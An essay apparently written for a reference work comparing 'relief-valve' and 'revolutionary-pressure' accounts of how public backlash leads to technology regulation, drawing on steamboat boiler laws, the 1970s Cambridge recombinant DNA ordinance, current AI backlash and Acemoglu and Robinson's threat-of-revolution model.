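# How public backlash constrains a technology: the relief-valve and revolutionary-pressure analogies

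## What the two analogies claim

A relief valve on a boiler or other closed vessel opens when the pressure inside reaches a set level and lets some of the steam escape. Engineers developed these valves for the steam boilers of the Industrial Revolution, which were prone to explode without them. The valve protects the boiler but does not put out the fire, so the pressure builds up again.

People who write about politics often describe public anger as pressure. The comparison recurs when large numbers of people fear or resent a technology, such as threshing machines in the nineteenth century, nuclear power in the twentieth, and artificial intelligence (AI) now. Two versions of it give rival accounts of how anger turns into law. On the relief-valve view, legal limits granted in time reduce public anger and so prevent more disruptive reactions. On the revolutionary-pressure view, governments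 and owners concede limits only when they face a credible threat of serious disruption. If the relief-valve view is right, critics of an industry can hope to get rules by documenting harm, and the industry's friends should want those rules early. Critics who rely on documentation will wait a long time if limits depend on a threat of disruption.

### Backlash and the ways it can end

Backlash here means sustained and widespread public hostility to a technology or industry, expressed through political action such as voting, lawsuits, marches, strikes or machine-breaking, and not only in opinion polls. Political scientists use the word in much the same way. Good Authority's explainer *Good to Know* (2024) defines backlash as a reaction that is intense, enduring, widespread and capable of damaging the cause that set it off. The definition used here leaves out the capacity for damage, because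 including it would make it hard to ask whether backlash changes anything.

The clause about polls matters because a technology can be widely disliked without any politician losing a seat over it. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a survey in which only 10 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. It also noted that AI policy had played no part in the 2024 presidential election and did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the country's most important problems.

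A backlash can end in five ways, and the boiler has a rough counterpart for each.

- **Fading:** people lose interest or lose heart, and no binding rule of any weight follows. The steam leaks away.
- **Repression:** the authorities use police, courts or troops to stop the protest while the technology carries on. Somebody has tied the valve shut.
- **Legal constraint:** binding rules under which the technology continues in altered form. This is the open valve.
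- **Abandonment:** the end of the technology's use or construction in a place, by a ban or by rules that make it uneconomic. This puts the fire out. A moratorium, which is a temporary halt to approvals or construction, may lead here or may turn out to be only a pause.
- **Upheaval:** disorder or political change that goes well beyond the technology that helped to provoke it. The boiler has burst.

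One outcome can follow another, as when repression holds for a few years and then gives way to a law. Outcomes can also differ between countries, and one may abandon a technology that its neighbour only regulates. A law, payment or right counts as a concession if those who grant it to an angry public could have refused.

### The relief-valve view

The relief-valve view consists of four linked claims. First, when a technology harms or frightens people, their anger builds for as long as nobody responds to it. Second, if the anger builds far enough, it leads to sabotage, blanket bans or revolt, which do more damage than regulation would. Third, legal limits lower the anger, either by reducing the harm or by persuading people that someone is in charge. Fourth, those in power can see this coming, so at least some of them will grant the limits before they are forced to. Steamboat boilers are the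 most literal historical case.

People with a good deal to lose are now making this argument. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the world's billionaires that it was in their interest to support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). McGuire reasons similarly about regulation in general, arguing that AI will disrupt people's lives and so create political pressure that the near-absence of federal rules "cannot withstand." McGuire thinks a draconian pause in AI development is equally unsustainable, which leaves legal constraint as the outcome to plan for.

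The sociologist Lewis Coser developed the underlying idea decades earlier, with a reservation that people who use it now tend to skip. In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Coser (1956) argued that hostility denied an outlet accumulates, and that when it breaks out, people bring all their old grievances to the fight along with the new one. Rigid societies that suppress conflict lose a useful warning signal and run the greatest danger of "catastrophic breakdown". Flexible societies let rival claims into the open and can then remove the cause of the dissatisfaction. But Coser used "safety-valve" for something weaker, an institution that gives people a substitute target or a way to let off aggression without changing the relationship that angered them. He called such institutions "incompletely functional" because the people who use them stop seeking a solution and seek only release. In Coser's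 terms, a public hearing that changes nothing is a safety valve, but the relief-valve view, despite its name, needs laws that do more than this, such as laws that reduce the number of injuries.

It can be hard to tell whether a law only relieves public pressure or also addresses its cause. The investor Mark Cuban wrote in June 2026 that "the fight against data centers has nothing to do with data centers", which had become a proxy for hatred of AI and of the wealth it concentrates. If he is right, a limit on how much water data centres use would relieve the pressure without addressing its cause. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared as the Public Turns Against Them*, reported the remark but was not sure that the public cared so little about electricity prices, water shortages and pollution. To the extent that people do care about these problems, the same limit would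 address a cause of the pressure.

### Two meanings of revolutionary pressure

The phrase "revolutionary pressure" can be a warning or a lever, and speakers slide from one to the other without noticing.

As a warning, the revolutionary-pressure analogy means that unrelieved anger ends in upheaval. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) described rich Americans drawing up their own remedies for AI-driven inequality, "anxious to defuse a populist revolt". It also quoted California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as saying that the pitchforks were already here. This warning is the second claim in the relief-valve chain, so anyone who offers it as a reason to regulate early holds the relief-valve view, however alarming their language. The warning is not evidence that revolt is coming, since people have motives for giving it. Good Authority gives the example of opponents of school desegregation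 in the 1950s, who predicted, often disingenuously, that moving too fast would only inflame white resentment.

As a lever, revolutionary pressure means that fear of upheaval extracts concessions which nothing else would. This is the real rival to the relief-valve view. Limits cost owners money and can lose governments revenue or allies, so those who can refuse them do so for as long as refusal carries little risk. Anger makes refusal risky only when it is organised enough to threaten something the powerful value, and they then concede roughly as much as the threat requires. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explained the extension of the vote as a concession elites made under threat of revolution. Leon Trotsky, as retold in *Theories of Revolution Reconsidered* (Aya 1979), compared popular discontent without organisation to steam outside a piston-cylinder, which disperses, though it is still the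 steam that moves things. On this view, releasing the pressure early would lose the concessions it could have won.

A weak point in the revolutionary-pressure analogy is the step from fear to concession. People who fear revolution can instead pay for more police or leave. Wilkins writes of tech billionaires preparing island compounds and private jets in case of revolution. If that is a fair account of their motives, their fear has not benefited the public.

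Both analogies assume that anger accumulates. In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, Aya and Tilly (1973) reject this assumption, arguing that when people revolt depends more on organisation and power than on accumulated grievances. The analogies differ on whether those in power act before they are forced to. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) asks the same question about the right to vote, namely whether the excluded won it by threatening to take power by other means or incumbent elites granted it voluntarily.

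The question is hard to settle because people can fear something that has not happened yet. In May 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption AI may cause, though no mob was demanding it. This could be voluntary early relief or a small payment in response to an anticipated threat, so the absence of unrest does not show that a concession was voluntary. Better evidence comes from cases where the harm was plain and the people who suffered it could threaten nobody. If they still got a law to address it, a threat was not necessary.

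### An illustration in numbers

A toy example makes the logic of accumulation easier to follow. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration; nobody measures anger in units. Suppose anger at some technology starts from nothing and grows by 10 units a year, and suppose upheaval follows when it reaches 60. With no law, the boiler bursts in year 6. Now let a law, in force from the start, drain 6 units a year. Anger still grows by 4 units a year, and 60 divided by 4 puts the burst in year 15. In general it comes in year

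B / (g − d),

where B is the bursting point, g the yearly growth and d the yearly drain. A law that drains 9 units postpones the burst to year 60, which most governments would happily call a success. But only a law that removes the whole yearly inflow, all 10 units, prevents it.

Each year of delay in passing the 6-unit law brings the burst forward by a year and a half. If the law arrives after three years, 30 units have already built up and the other 30 take another seven and a half years, so the burst comes after ten and a half years instead of fifteen. A single payment that removes 30 units, with no further relief, delays the burst by three years.

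Even a law that removes the full 10 units works better if it passes early. Passed after one year, it holds anger steady at 10; passed after five, it holds anger steady at 50. Suppose a trigger event, meaning an accident, death or scandal that turns diffuse worry into political demand, then adds 15 units in a week. Anger rises to 25 in the country that acted after one year, which has an unpleasant week, and to 65 in the country that waited five years, which has an upheaval.

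The same arithmetic applies to the lever. If a government ignores anger below 50 and drains 15 units a year only while anger is above that level, anger climbs to 50 and stays near it. The boiler may never burst, but it remains close to bursting, and the public never gets a law it can rely on.

In reality, growth would not stay at 10. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* notes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave regulation time to catch up. When a technology and its harms spread within a few years, g rises, and a law that once removed the whole inflow no longer does. The example also assumes that people do not forget, and that winning one law does not lead them to want another.

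### What each analogy predicts

The analogies differ most visibly in the timing of laws. On the relief-valve view, laws should arrive after harm has become plain and the public is angry, but before serious disorder. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes such a sequence as a common reform cycle, in which problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers typically respond with new oversight. Its examples are cars, television and the internet. If fear drives reform, well-documented harms can go for decades without a law, and laws should cluster during or just after the periods when owners and ministers had most to fear. The bare warning predicts upheaval where no law came, but not when any law would come.

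On the relief-valve view, most protesters should go home after a law passes. Those who remain should have narrower complaints, and the radicals among them should find it harder to recruit. Coser expected that people who can pursue a conflict openly would stay with "the facts of the case" and not bring up older hostilities. On the lever view, protesters have a reason to stay organised, because it is difficult to believe a promise that its maker could break once the threat has passed. Economists call this a commitment problem. Protesters who have seen a threat work may also make another. A movement that disbands after a modest law and stays disbanded is therefore evidence for the relief-valve view, while a law that legislators weaken soon after the crowds have gone is evidence for the lever view.

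On the relief-valve view, the technology survives under rules, and perhaps spreads further because people trust it more. According to Brookings, earlier battles over industrial power protected consumers and workers and also preserved capitalism. On the lever view, the technology's fate depends on how strong the threat is. A weak threat leaves it untouched, a moderate one brings rules that last about as long as the fear does, and a strong one may lead to abandonment, if that is what the protesters want. *Artificial Debates*, a 2026 blog post on populism and AI, calls it naive to expect a manageable public that asks for sensible regulation. It predicts that some opportunistic political force will instead build an organised movement around a simpler demand, to ban AI.

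Two rival views don't use the boiler analogy. One is that backlash changes little, because angry publics lose, turn to other things, or win laws that end in capture, where regulation comes to serve the industry it was supposed to restrain. The other is that backlash has large and harmful effects, because it destroys technologies whose benefits would have outweighed the harm people feared.

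## The case for early legal relief

The relief-valve argument is older than most of the technologies people now apply it to. In March 1831 Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and Whig politician, used it in his *Speech On The Reform Bill of 1832* to ask the House of Commons to let the English middle class help elect it. His advice was "Reform, that you may preserve." He argued that if Parliament waited, the discontented would grow in number, demand more and organise better, until ministers could "neither refuse with authority nor concede with grace." He pointed to Ireland, where Parliament had denied Catholics full political rights until 1829. There, he said, the spirit of liberty, "debarred from its natural outlet, found a vent by forbidden passages", and ministers had to tolerate the conduct of rebels because they had refused people the rights of subjects.

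Macaulay opposed universal suffrage because he thought it would produce a destructive revolution, and he supported the Bill as the best security against one. He wanted Parliament to admit those it could safely admit so that it could go on excluding the rest. His argument was about how little to concede as well as how early. He also knew that he could not settle the matter by appealing to history. In a speech that December, extracted in *Thomas Babington Macaulay on the course of history (1831)*, he remarked that one interpreter blames the French Revolution on concession and another on the obstinacy of an arbitrary government.

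Theodore Roosevelt, US president from 1901 to 1909, applied the argument to industry. In his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Frederic Adrian Delano* (1905), he warned a railroad executive that if the government did not regulate business, there would be a movement for public ownership of the railroads, or laws of a "drastic and damaging character". He was angrier in January 1908, in his *Message to Congress on Worker's Compensation* (American Presidency Project, 1908). Those who fought federal control of the great corporations, he wrote, were "laying up a day of wrath" for the corporations themselves. He expected state legislation rather than revolution. If Congress did nothing, the states would pass their own laws, some wise, some extreme, and many useless because federal courts would strike them down. He also warned men of property not to rely on the politicians who defended them, because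 they would change sides as soon as public feeling made it advantageous.

The socialist leader Eugene Debs despised this reasoning. In a 1908 text in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Equality of Reward*, he said Roosevelt had told Congress that he intervened in the anthracite coal strike because it was the only way to head off socialism. Debs added that the president's commission then settled the strike in the interest of the mine owners. Debs was hostile to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt expressed much the same fear in his letter about public ownership of the railroads.

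Neither politician explained why a law should calm anyone. Coser's account of safety-valve institutions, which let people release anger without changing its cause, comes closer because it rests on a distinction between two kinds of conflict. In what Coser called realistic conflict, people want a specific result from whoever is frustrating them, and they will stop fighting if another means of getting it works better. In nonrealistic conflict, people need to release tension, and almost any target will do. A law can therefore replace a realistic conflict but can do little about a nonrealistic one. For example, a limit on data centres' water use would satisfy residents who fear for their supply, but not people who oppose the building only because it is the nearest thing connected with AI. Coser expected nonrealistic conflict to be more common in rigid societies, where people cannot press their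 claims directly. On his account, a government that refuses claims for long enough may create anger that laws cannot relieve.

### How a law is supposed to calm people

The simplest way is for a law to reduce the number of injuries or make somebody pay for them, so that people have less to be angry about. Roosevelt's example was a girl who loses a hand in an unguarded factory machine. Without an employers' liability law, she bears the whole cost of the accident, and everyone who profited from her work pays nothing. Such a law makes the employer pay, and the employer can spread the cost through insurance.

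A law may also give people a sense of control before it has reduced any harm. They know where to complain, that somebody inspects the machine, and that they had a say in the rules. This effect depends on what people believe, so even a committee with no power can produce it for a while. But redress can make a harm rarer without the public noticing.

Laws are also expected to split a movement, because some of its members would settle for rules while others want the technology gone or its owners overthrown. When the moderates leave, the movement loses their money and respectability. Macaulay was counting on this when he proposed to give the vote to the middle class but not to labourers. Radicals can anticipate the loss, which helps to explain Debs's contempt for a president who wanted to take away his recruits.

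### Steamboat boilers

Redress was the main thing that relieved public pressure over American steamboats. Their boilers often exploded, usually at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed them water ran off the engine and stopped when the boat did. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces how Congress reacted to one disaster after another. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A member of the House introduced a bill to inquire into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it failed. The *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, after which the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. The Institute's team spent years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Legislation failed again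 in 1832. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151, and within three months Congress passed the country's first federal safety law.

*Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why the 1838 Act was weak. Federal judges, who often lived far from the ports, appointed the inspectors. The Act set no qualifications for inspectors and no standard for a sound boiler. Inspectors lived on five-dollar fees from the owners whose boats they examined, and a captain who disliked one inspector could go to a more lenient one. Congress otherwise relied on punishment. Any explosion counted as evidence of negligence, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced a charge of manslaughter. Juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought eighteen cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine convicted men had their penalties reduced or cancelled.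 The Act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This rule may have caused explosions, because in some conditions opening the valve by hand could set one off.

People complained about the Act almost from the start, and new disasters kept them complaining. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimates of Langlois and colleagues, which imply 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, but it was a very bad year by either count.

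Under the Act that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852, inspectors now had to test boilers once a year with water pressurized to one and a half times the boiler's working limit, which was 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler. They also checked the pumps, gauges and iron. Where they thought it necessary, they could have one safety valve "taken wholly from the control" of the crew, so that an engineer in a hurry could not hold it shut. The government paid for inspections, and inspectors could license engineers and pilots.

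The table pools Langlois and colleagues' yearly estimates for passengers and crew on the western rivers. It leaves out 1838 and 1852, the years Congress passed the two Acts.

| Period | Traffic per year (million person-miles) | Explosion deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1837, before either Act | 342 | 65 | 189 |
| 1839–1851, under the weak Act | 1,141 | 101 | 89 |
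| 1853–1860, under the strong Act | 2,594 | 72 | 28 |

Between the first period and the second, the risk per mile travelled fell by half, but traffic more than tripled, so annual deaths rose by more than half. Steamboat owners correctly protested to Congress in 1840 that their boats were constantly getting safer. But the public read about the deaths, and nobody at the time could calculate the risk per mile. A technology can provoke more anger even as it becomes less dangerous, because more people use it.

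The falling trend makes it harder to say what either law achieved. Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the years 1825 to 1860, allowing for the trend, the age of the fleet and how heavily the boats were loaded. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act but a large one from the 1852 Act. The 1852 Act's coefficient on the logarithm of the explosion rate was −1.049, which means explosions fell to roughly 35% of what the trend alone would have produced. Their forecast from the earlier pattern, multiplied by the actual traffic, gives about 130 explosions for 1853 to 1860, compared with about 47 that occurred. The effect disappeared when they moved the supposed date of the law to 1848 or 1850, which is some evidence that the law caused it. Still, a pump that kept working while the boat was docked had come into wide use just before 1852, and the three economists suspect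 that federal research did more for safety in the long run than federal rules did.

Supporters considered the law a great success. In August 1853 an engineer who had lobbied for it wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that he believed no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, compared with more than 500 deaths in the same months of 1852. He also wrote that Cornelius Vanderbilt and other owners had opposed the bill so strongly that its framers exempted ferries, tugs and small canal boats to get it passed. Collisions later became a greater danger than explosions. Scientific American counted 487 lives lost on steamers in 1860, at least 308 of them in collisions.

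If Congress had done nothing, explosions would most likely have kept killing passengers for years, though less and less often, without provoking a wider backlash. Neither history of the law describes riots at the docks or a movement to abolish steamboats. The bill to consider outlawing high-pressure boilers died in 1824, and traffic on the western rivers, measured in person-miles, grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky had passed steamboat laws before 1838, but these did little and could not govern boats that crossed state lines.

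The steamboat laws are therefore good evidence for the relief-valve view's claim that governments can concede without a credible threat of disorder. Travellers who could not make such a threat won a law over the opposition of powerful owners, though they had some power because they could vote and their deaths made news. The laws are no evidence that relief prevents upheaval, because no upheaval was coming. The relief did not come early either, since Congress took 28 years after the *Aetna* to pass a law that worked.

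### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the public wanted rules for recombinant DNA research before anybody had been hurt, so there was no injury to redress and a sense of control mattered more. This research joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had publicly raised worries about its dangers at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Federal guidelines from the National Institutes of Health graded experiments by how strictly a laboratory had to contain them. In June 1976 a local newspaper revealed that Harvard planned a new laboratory for some of the riskier work. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and was furious to learn of the plan from the press.

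The city council held a public hearing on 23 June. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that high-school students opened it by singing "This Land is Your Land", and professors and deans then testified to a packed hall. Vellucci asked the scientists whether they ever had accidents. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that he wanted a two-year moratorium. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council instead voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the two strictest containment classes, P3 and P4, according to a contemporary report, Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less risky work could continue.

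The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of nine citizens, to recommend what to do next. The moratorium ran for three more months while the panel worked. In December the panel recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra local safeguards. The council wrote these into law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

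The ordinance that Cambridge City Council (1977) adopted required each laboratory to write a safety manual and train its staff, and assigned a city biohazards committee to oversee the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that the rules also went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring each institution's own safety committee to include a representative of the laboratory technicians. This gave the technicians who would handle the organisms a say in safety alongside the scientists who designed the experiments.

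The council passed the permanent ordinance unanimously, seven months after splitting five to four over a three-month pause. Vellucci had fought for a ban to the end, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* described him as admitting defeat, but he too voted for the ordinance. The citizen board is the most likely reason for the agreement. Its members did not depend on Harvard for their living, and opponents could hardly accuse them of speaking for the laboratories. It is also possible that Vellucci saw he had lost and preferred to be on the winning side.

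This time there was a real risk of something worse, though only for the scientists. The mayor supported a ban, and a single vote had decided the first moratorium. Even the short pause did harm. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy, and went on to develop important methods for isolating genes. A two-year halt might have driven out more people like him. But no one was threatening to riot, and a ban would have moved the research elsewhere without ending it, so the ordinance at most kept the research from being abandoned locally.

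Admirers of the ordinance most like to cite what happened later. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and a fifty-year retrospective in Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the boom in Kendall Square. The debate could plausibly have helped, because a company that moved to Cambridge knew which rules it would face, and its neighbours had already had the argument. When residents called in 1980 for strict rules on commercial manufacture using DNA, the city already had a procedure that could keep the new worry from becoming a new crisis. The council revived the dormant review board and sent the question there, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*.

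But Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies with or without an ordinance, and there is no identical city without one to compare Cambridge with. The feared accidents did not happen either, so some of the anger would probably have faded by itself. In Washington, a debate over federal legislation ended without a law. The safest conclusion is that strict local rules did not stop an industry from growing, which many of the scientists at the 1976 hearing would have doubted. The rules have also lasted. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for a city committee, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, with at least three members appointed by the city manager.

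### The argument as people make it about AI

In April 2026, after an attack on his San Francisco home, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that public anxiety about AI was justified but that people should de-escalate and work through the democratic process. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton agreed about democracy, which he said gives people "a feeling of control over their own lives." He argued that people who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws will be much less likely to turn to violence.

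Newton relied on the sense of control that the Cambridge board seems to have provided, but he gave no evidence that it would restrain the people most likely to attack someone. In the same column, he called the recent attackers too disturbed to see that violence would not stop AI. If so, a law on model safety probably would not have stopped them. His argument is stronger for the much larger number of people who might otherwise come to excuse such attacks or join a movement that excuses them.

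Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, reported in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) that fourteen US states were considering moratoria on data centres while they studied the effects on local communities. If implemented, she wrote, these "may release some of the pressure driving anti-tech violence." She reasons that violence can look like the only option left to some people who trust neither the government nor AI companies. In the polls she cites, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use it. She also draws on Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who argues that the danger grows when nobody is clearly responsible for AI's harms and when the technology moves faster than any remedy.

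Abrams feared a bad response to the opposition as much as no response. Police agencies had begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat, and she argued that wider surveillance would confirm what the opponents already believed. Coser similarly argued that societies that suppress conflict lose the warning it provides. But Abrams did not think moratoria were enough. She called them reactive and wanted the government to separate itself from the technology industry's leaders. The Cambridge case supports her caution. Its moratorium worked because a panel spent the six months writing rules that the council then adopted. If a state halts construction for a year and learns nothing, it will face the same opposition afterwards, possibly from more people.

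Dario Amodei of Anthropic appealed to the billionaires who would pay for relief. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he first defended taxing them on moral grounds, because he expected AI to produce extreme inequality. For readers whom this did not persuade, he appealed to self-interest by warning billionaires of a tax "designed by a mob." That warning is better known than the rest of his argument. It resembles Roosevelt's warning about state laws, since both present bad legislation as the alternative. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune pointed out that Amodei's remedies also suited his company's position in the market. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but added that this did not make it insincere.

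Amodei and Abrams disagree about which laws would count as relief. Amodei thought the backlash against AI could be a useful corrective but was badly aimed. He thought the real concerns were about concentrated wealth and power, which banning data centres would not address, and that the water data centres use was not really a problem. Abrams counted moratoria on data centres among the measures that might calm people.

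With steamboats, the public was angry about exploding boilers, which were also the real danger, so the same law could address both. With AI, people may be complaining about something other than the more serious danger that experts see. A law that answers their complaints may then leave that danger in place, and a law aimed at the danger may not calm anyone. A tax on AI fortunes, for example, will not satisfy a town that is worried about its wells. To prevent disorder, legislators have to start with what people say is wrong, even when they think people are mistaken, and then find a way to deal with the other dangers.

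### Companies that warn of anger and fight the laws

An obvious objection to AI companies making this argument is that they lobby against the laws that would provide the relief. In Platformer, Casey Newton listed OpenAI's record. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. It lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm from its models if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which is a reason to treat his tone with caution, but the positions he lists are matters of fact. Axios reported that OpenAI also published a policy blueprint in April 2026 proposing a public wealth fund,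 taxes on the returns from AI and a four-day working week.

OpenAI is not unusual among technology companies. Abrams cites figures showing that some of the largest spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months, and that their spending has nearly doubled since 2020.

The argument could be true even if the person making it is insincere, since laws might calm people either way. OpenAI's spending to delay or weaken several of the laws in question casts more doubt on the claim that people in power see trouble coming and grant limits before they have to. The executives who describe the danger most vividly are as well placed as anyone to act on it.

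A company can sincerely want regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would bind it, because a calmer public benefits the whole industry while the cost of a particular rule falls on the companies that must obey it. Steamboat owners behaved similarly. Those on the western rivers came to support a new inspection system, but one in which the government paid for inspections. Owners also pressed for engineers to be licensed, which may have shifted some training costs away from the owners, and they persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

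The relief-valve view can survive this objection if relief is expected to come from legislators rather than from owners acting voluntarily. Roosevelt addressed his warning about a day of wrath to Congress and assumed that the corporations would resist. Cambridge's council overrode two of the city's most powerful institutions within eight months. But legislators who listen mainly to the industry may pass something like the 1838 Act, under which inspectors depended on the owners for their fees. The Illinois bill, as Newton describes it, would carry a similar risk, because the public would see a new AI law while the company became harder to sue, and people who later discovered this would have an additional grievance.

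Another passage in Amodei's essay raises a deeper problem for his advice to billionaires. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If AI removes that need, ordinary people lose their economic leverage and the social contract may stop working. The mob he warns about would then have more to be angry about but be easier to ignore, and a billionaire who cared only about self-interest could decide to wait.

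## The case that constraint has to be forced

The revolutionary-pressure view predicts that people who can refuse a limit will keep refusing until refusal becomes dangerous. A billionaire who waits for the public to lose its leverage fits this prediction. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have stated the idea most precisely. They wanted to explain why elites in Europe and Latin America gave poorer people the vote, but their reasoning applies to any concession that leaves the powerful worse off.

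### The threat-of-revolution model

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* divides society into a small rich elite, which controls the government, and a much larger group of poorer citizens. The citizens cannot vote, but now and then they organise well enough to strike, riot or overthrow the government. The rich can then repress them, pay them or share power with them.

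The threat is real only if the citizens would gain by carrying it out. Call the country's total income Y. The rich hold a share θ of it, so the citizens live on (1 − θ)Y. In the model a revolt always succeeds and the citizens take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ of the income and leaves (1 − μ)Y. Revolt therefore pays when

(1 − μ)Y > (1 − θ)Y,

which simplifies to θ > μ. The number of citizens drops out, because the same people divide the income in both cases.

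Suppose total income is 100, the rich hold 60 percent of it, and a revolt would destroy 40 percent. The citizens have 40 now and would have 60 after a revolt, so they would gain by revolting. If the rich instead held 40 percent and a revolt would destroy 60 percent, the citizens would drop from 60 to 40 by revolting, so the rich could safely ignore them.

In the first country, the rich can buy peace by handing over 20 a year, a third of their income. If repression would cost them less than that, they repress. The full model also counts the waste that taxes cause. Acemoglu (2026) concludes in the lecture slides *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* that greater inequality gives citizens more to gain from a revolt, but also gives the rich more to lose by sharing power, which makes them more willing to use force. In the model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.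 If the same logic holds for technologies, those in power are more likely to repress a very expensive demand than to make it law.

When θ > μ, the citizens would gain from a revolt as a group, but that is not enough to make any one of them take part. Someone who stays at home enjoys the results of a successful revolt without the danger. Movements get around this by rewarding the people who take part. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of the Viet Minh, who gave land to Vietnamese peasants who cooperated, although the Communist leadership preferred collective farms. Few movements can keep this up for long, so the citizens' power comes and goes, and the rest of the theory depends on this.

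### Why a payment may not be enough

The rich can pay 20 this year, but the citizens also care about next year. They know that once the crowd has gone home, the rich will have no reason to keep paying. This commitment problem can produce a revolt that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

Suppose people value income at 90 percent of what the same income would be worth a year earlier, and that in any future year the citizens have a one-in-five chance of being able to threaten a revolt again. The rich pay only in years when there is a threat. The table shows the total the citizens can expect from now on.

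| What the citizens receive | Value today |
|---|---|
| 40 a year and no payments | 400 |
| 40 a year, plus all 60 of the rich's income in every year of threat | 568 |
| 40 a year, plus 20 every year | 600 |
| 60 a year after a revolt | 600 |

The second row consists of the basic 400, a payment of 60 now, and 108 for the payments that may follow. The total is 568, which is less than 600, so the citizens revolt even though the rich have offered everything they earn this year. A payment a third of that size is enough if it arrives every year. The model assumes that people who would gain nothing from a revolt stay at home. The rich cannot credibly promise yearly payments while they hold all the power, but they can give the vote to the citizens, who then set the taxes.

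Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, illustrate the point with J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for the vote in Britain in the 1830s and called it "a knife and fork question". He wanted every working man to have a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. Working men could have used their strength to demand these things directly, but they would have had them only while they remained strong, whereas the vote could also secure them for later. Institutions like the vote tend to last because parties and unions grow up around them and will fight to keep them.

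The model also implies that if the threat returned every second year on average, a payment of about 36 each time it did would satisfy the citizens, and the rich would not have to share power. People need an institution instead of payments when their power to frighten a government will soon pass.

Public anger after an accident usually passes. On this reasoning, a fund or pledge a company announces in the week of the accident is worth little, because the company decides later whether to honour it. A law that gives later decisions to an inspector, a court or a union is worth more. The locked safety valve in the 1852 steamboat law worked on this principle.

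The commitment problem has limits. If citizens can punish a broken promise at the next opportunity, the rich have some reason to keep paying in quiet years, and Acemoglu shows that this makes larger promises credible, up to a point. In another model in the same slides, the rich respond to democracy by spending more on informal influence, which can cancel what the citizens gained from the vote.

### Evidence from the history of the vote

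Threats of revolution are hard to measure because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues looked instead at revolutions abroad, which might alarm rulers at home. In March 1848, for instance, the Danish king learned of the fighting in Vienna and Berlin and offered a liberal constitution to the crowd outside his palace. Between 1820 and 1938, a revolution in one European country was associated with a 75 percent increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. An increase of that size would raise a 10 percent chance of reform to about 16 percent.

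A study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007 used droughts to separate the effect of riots from other causes of reform. Riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Related research covers the riots before Britain's 1832 Reform Act.

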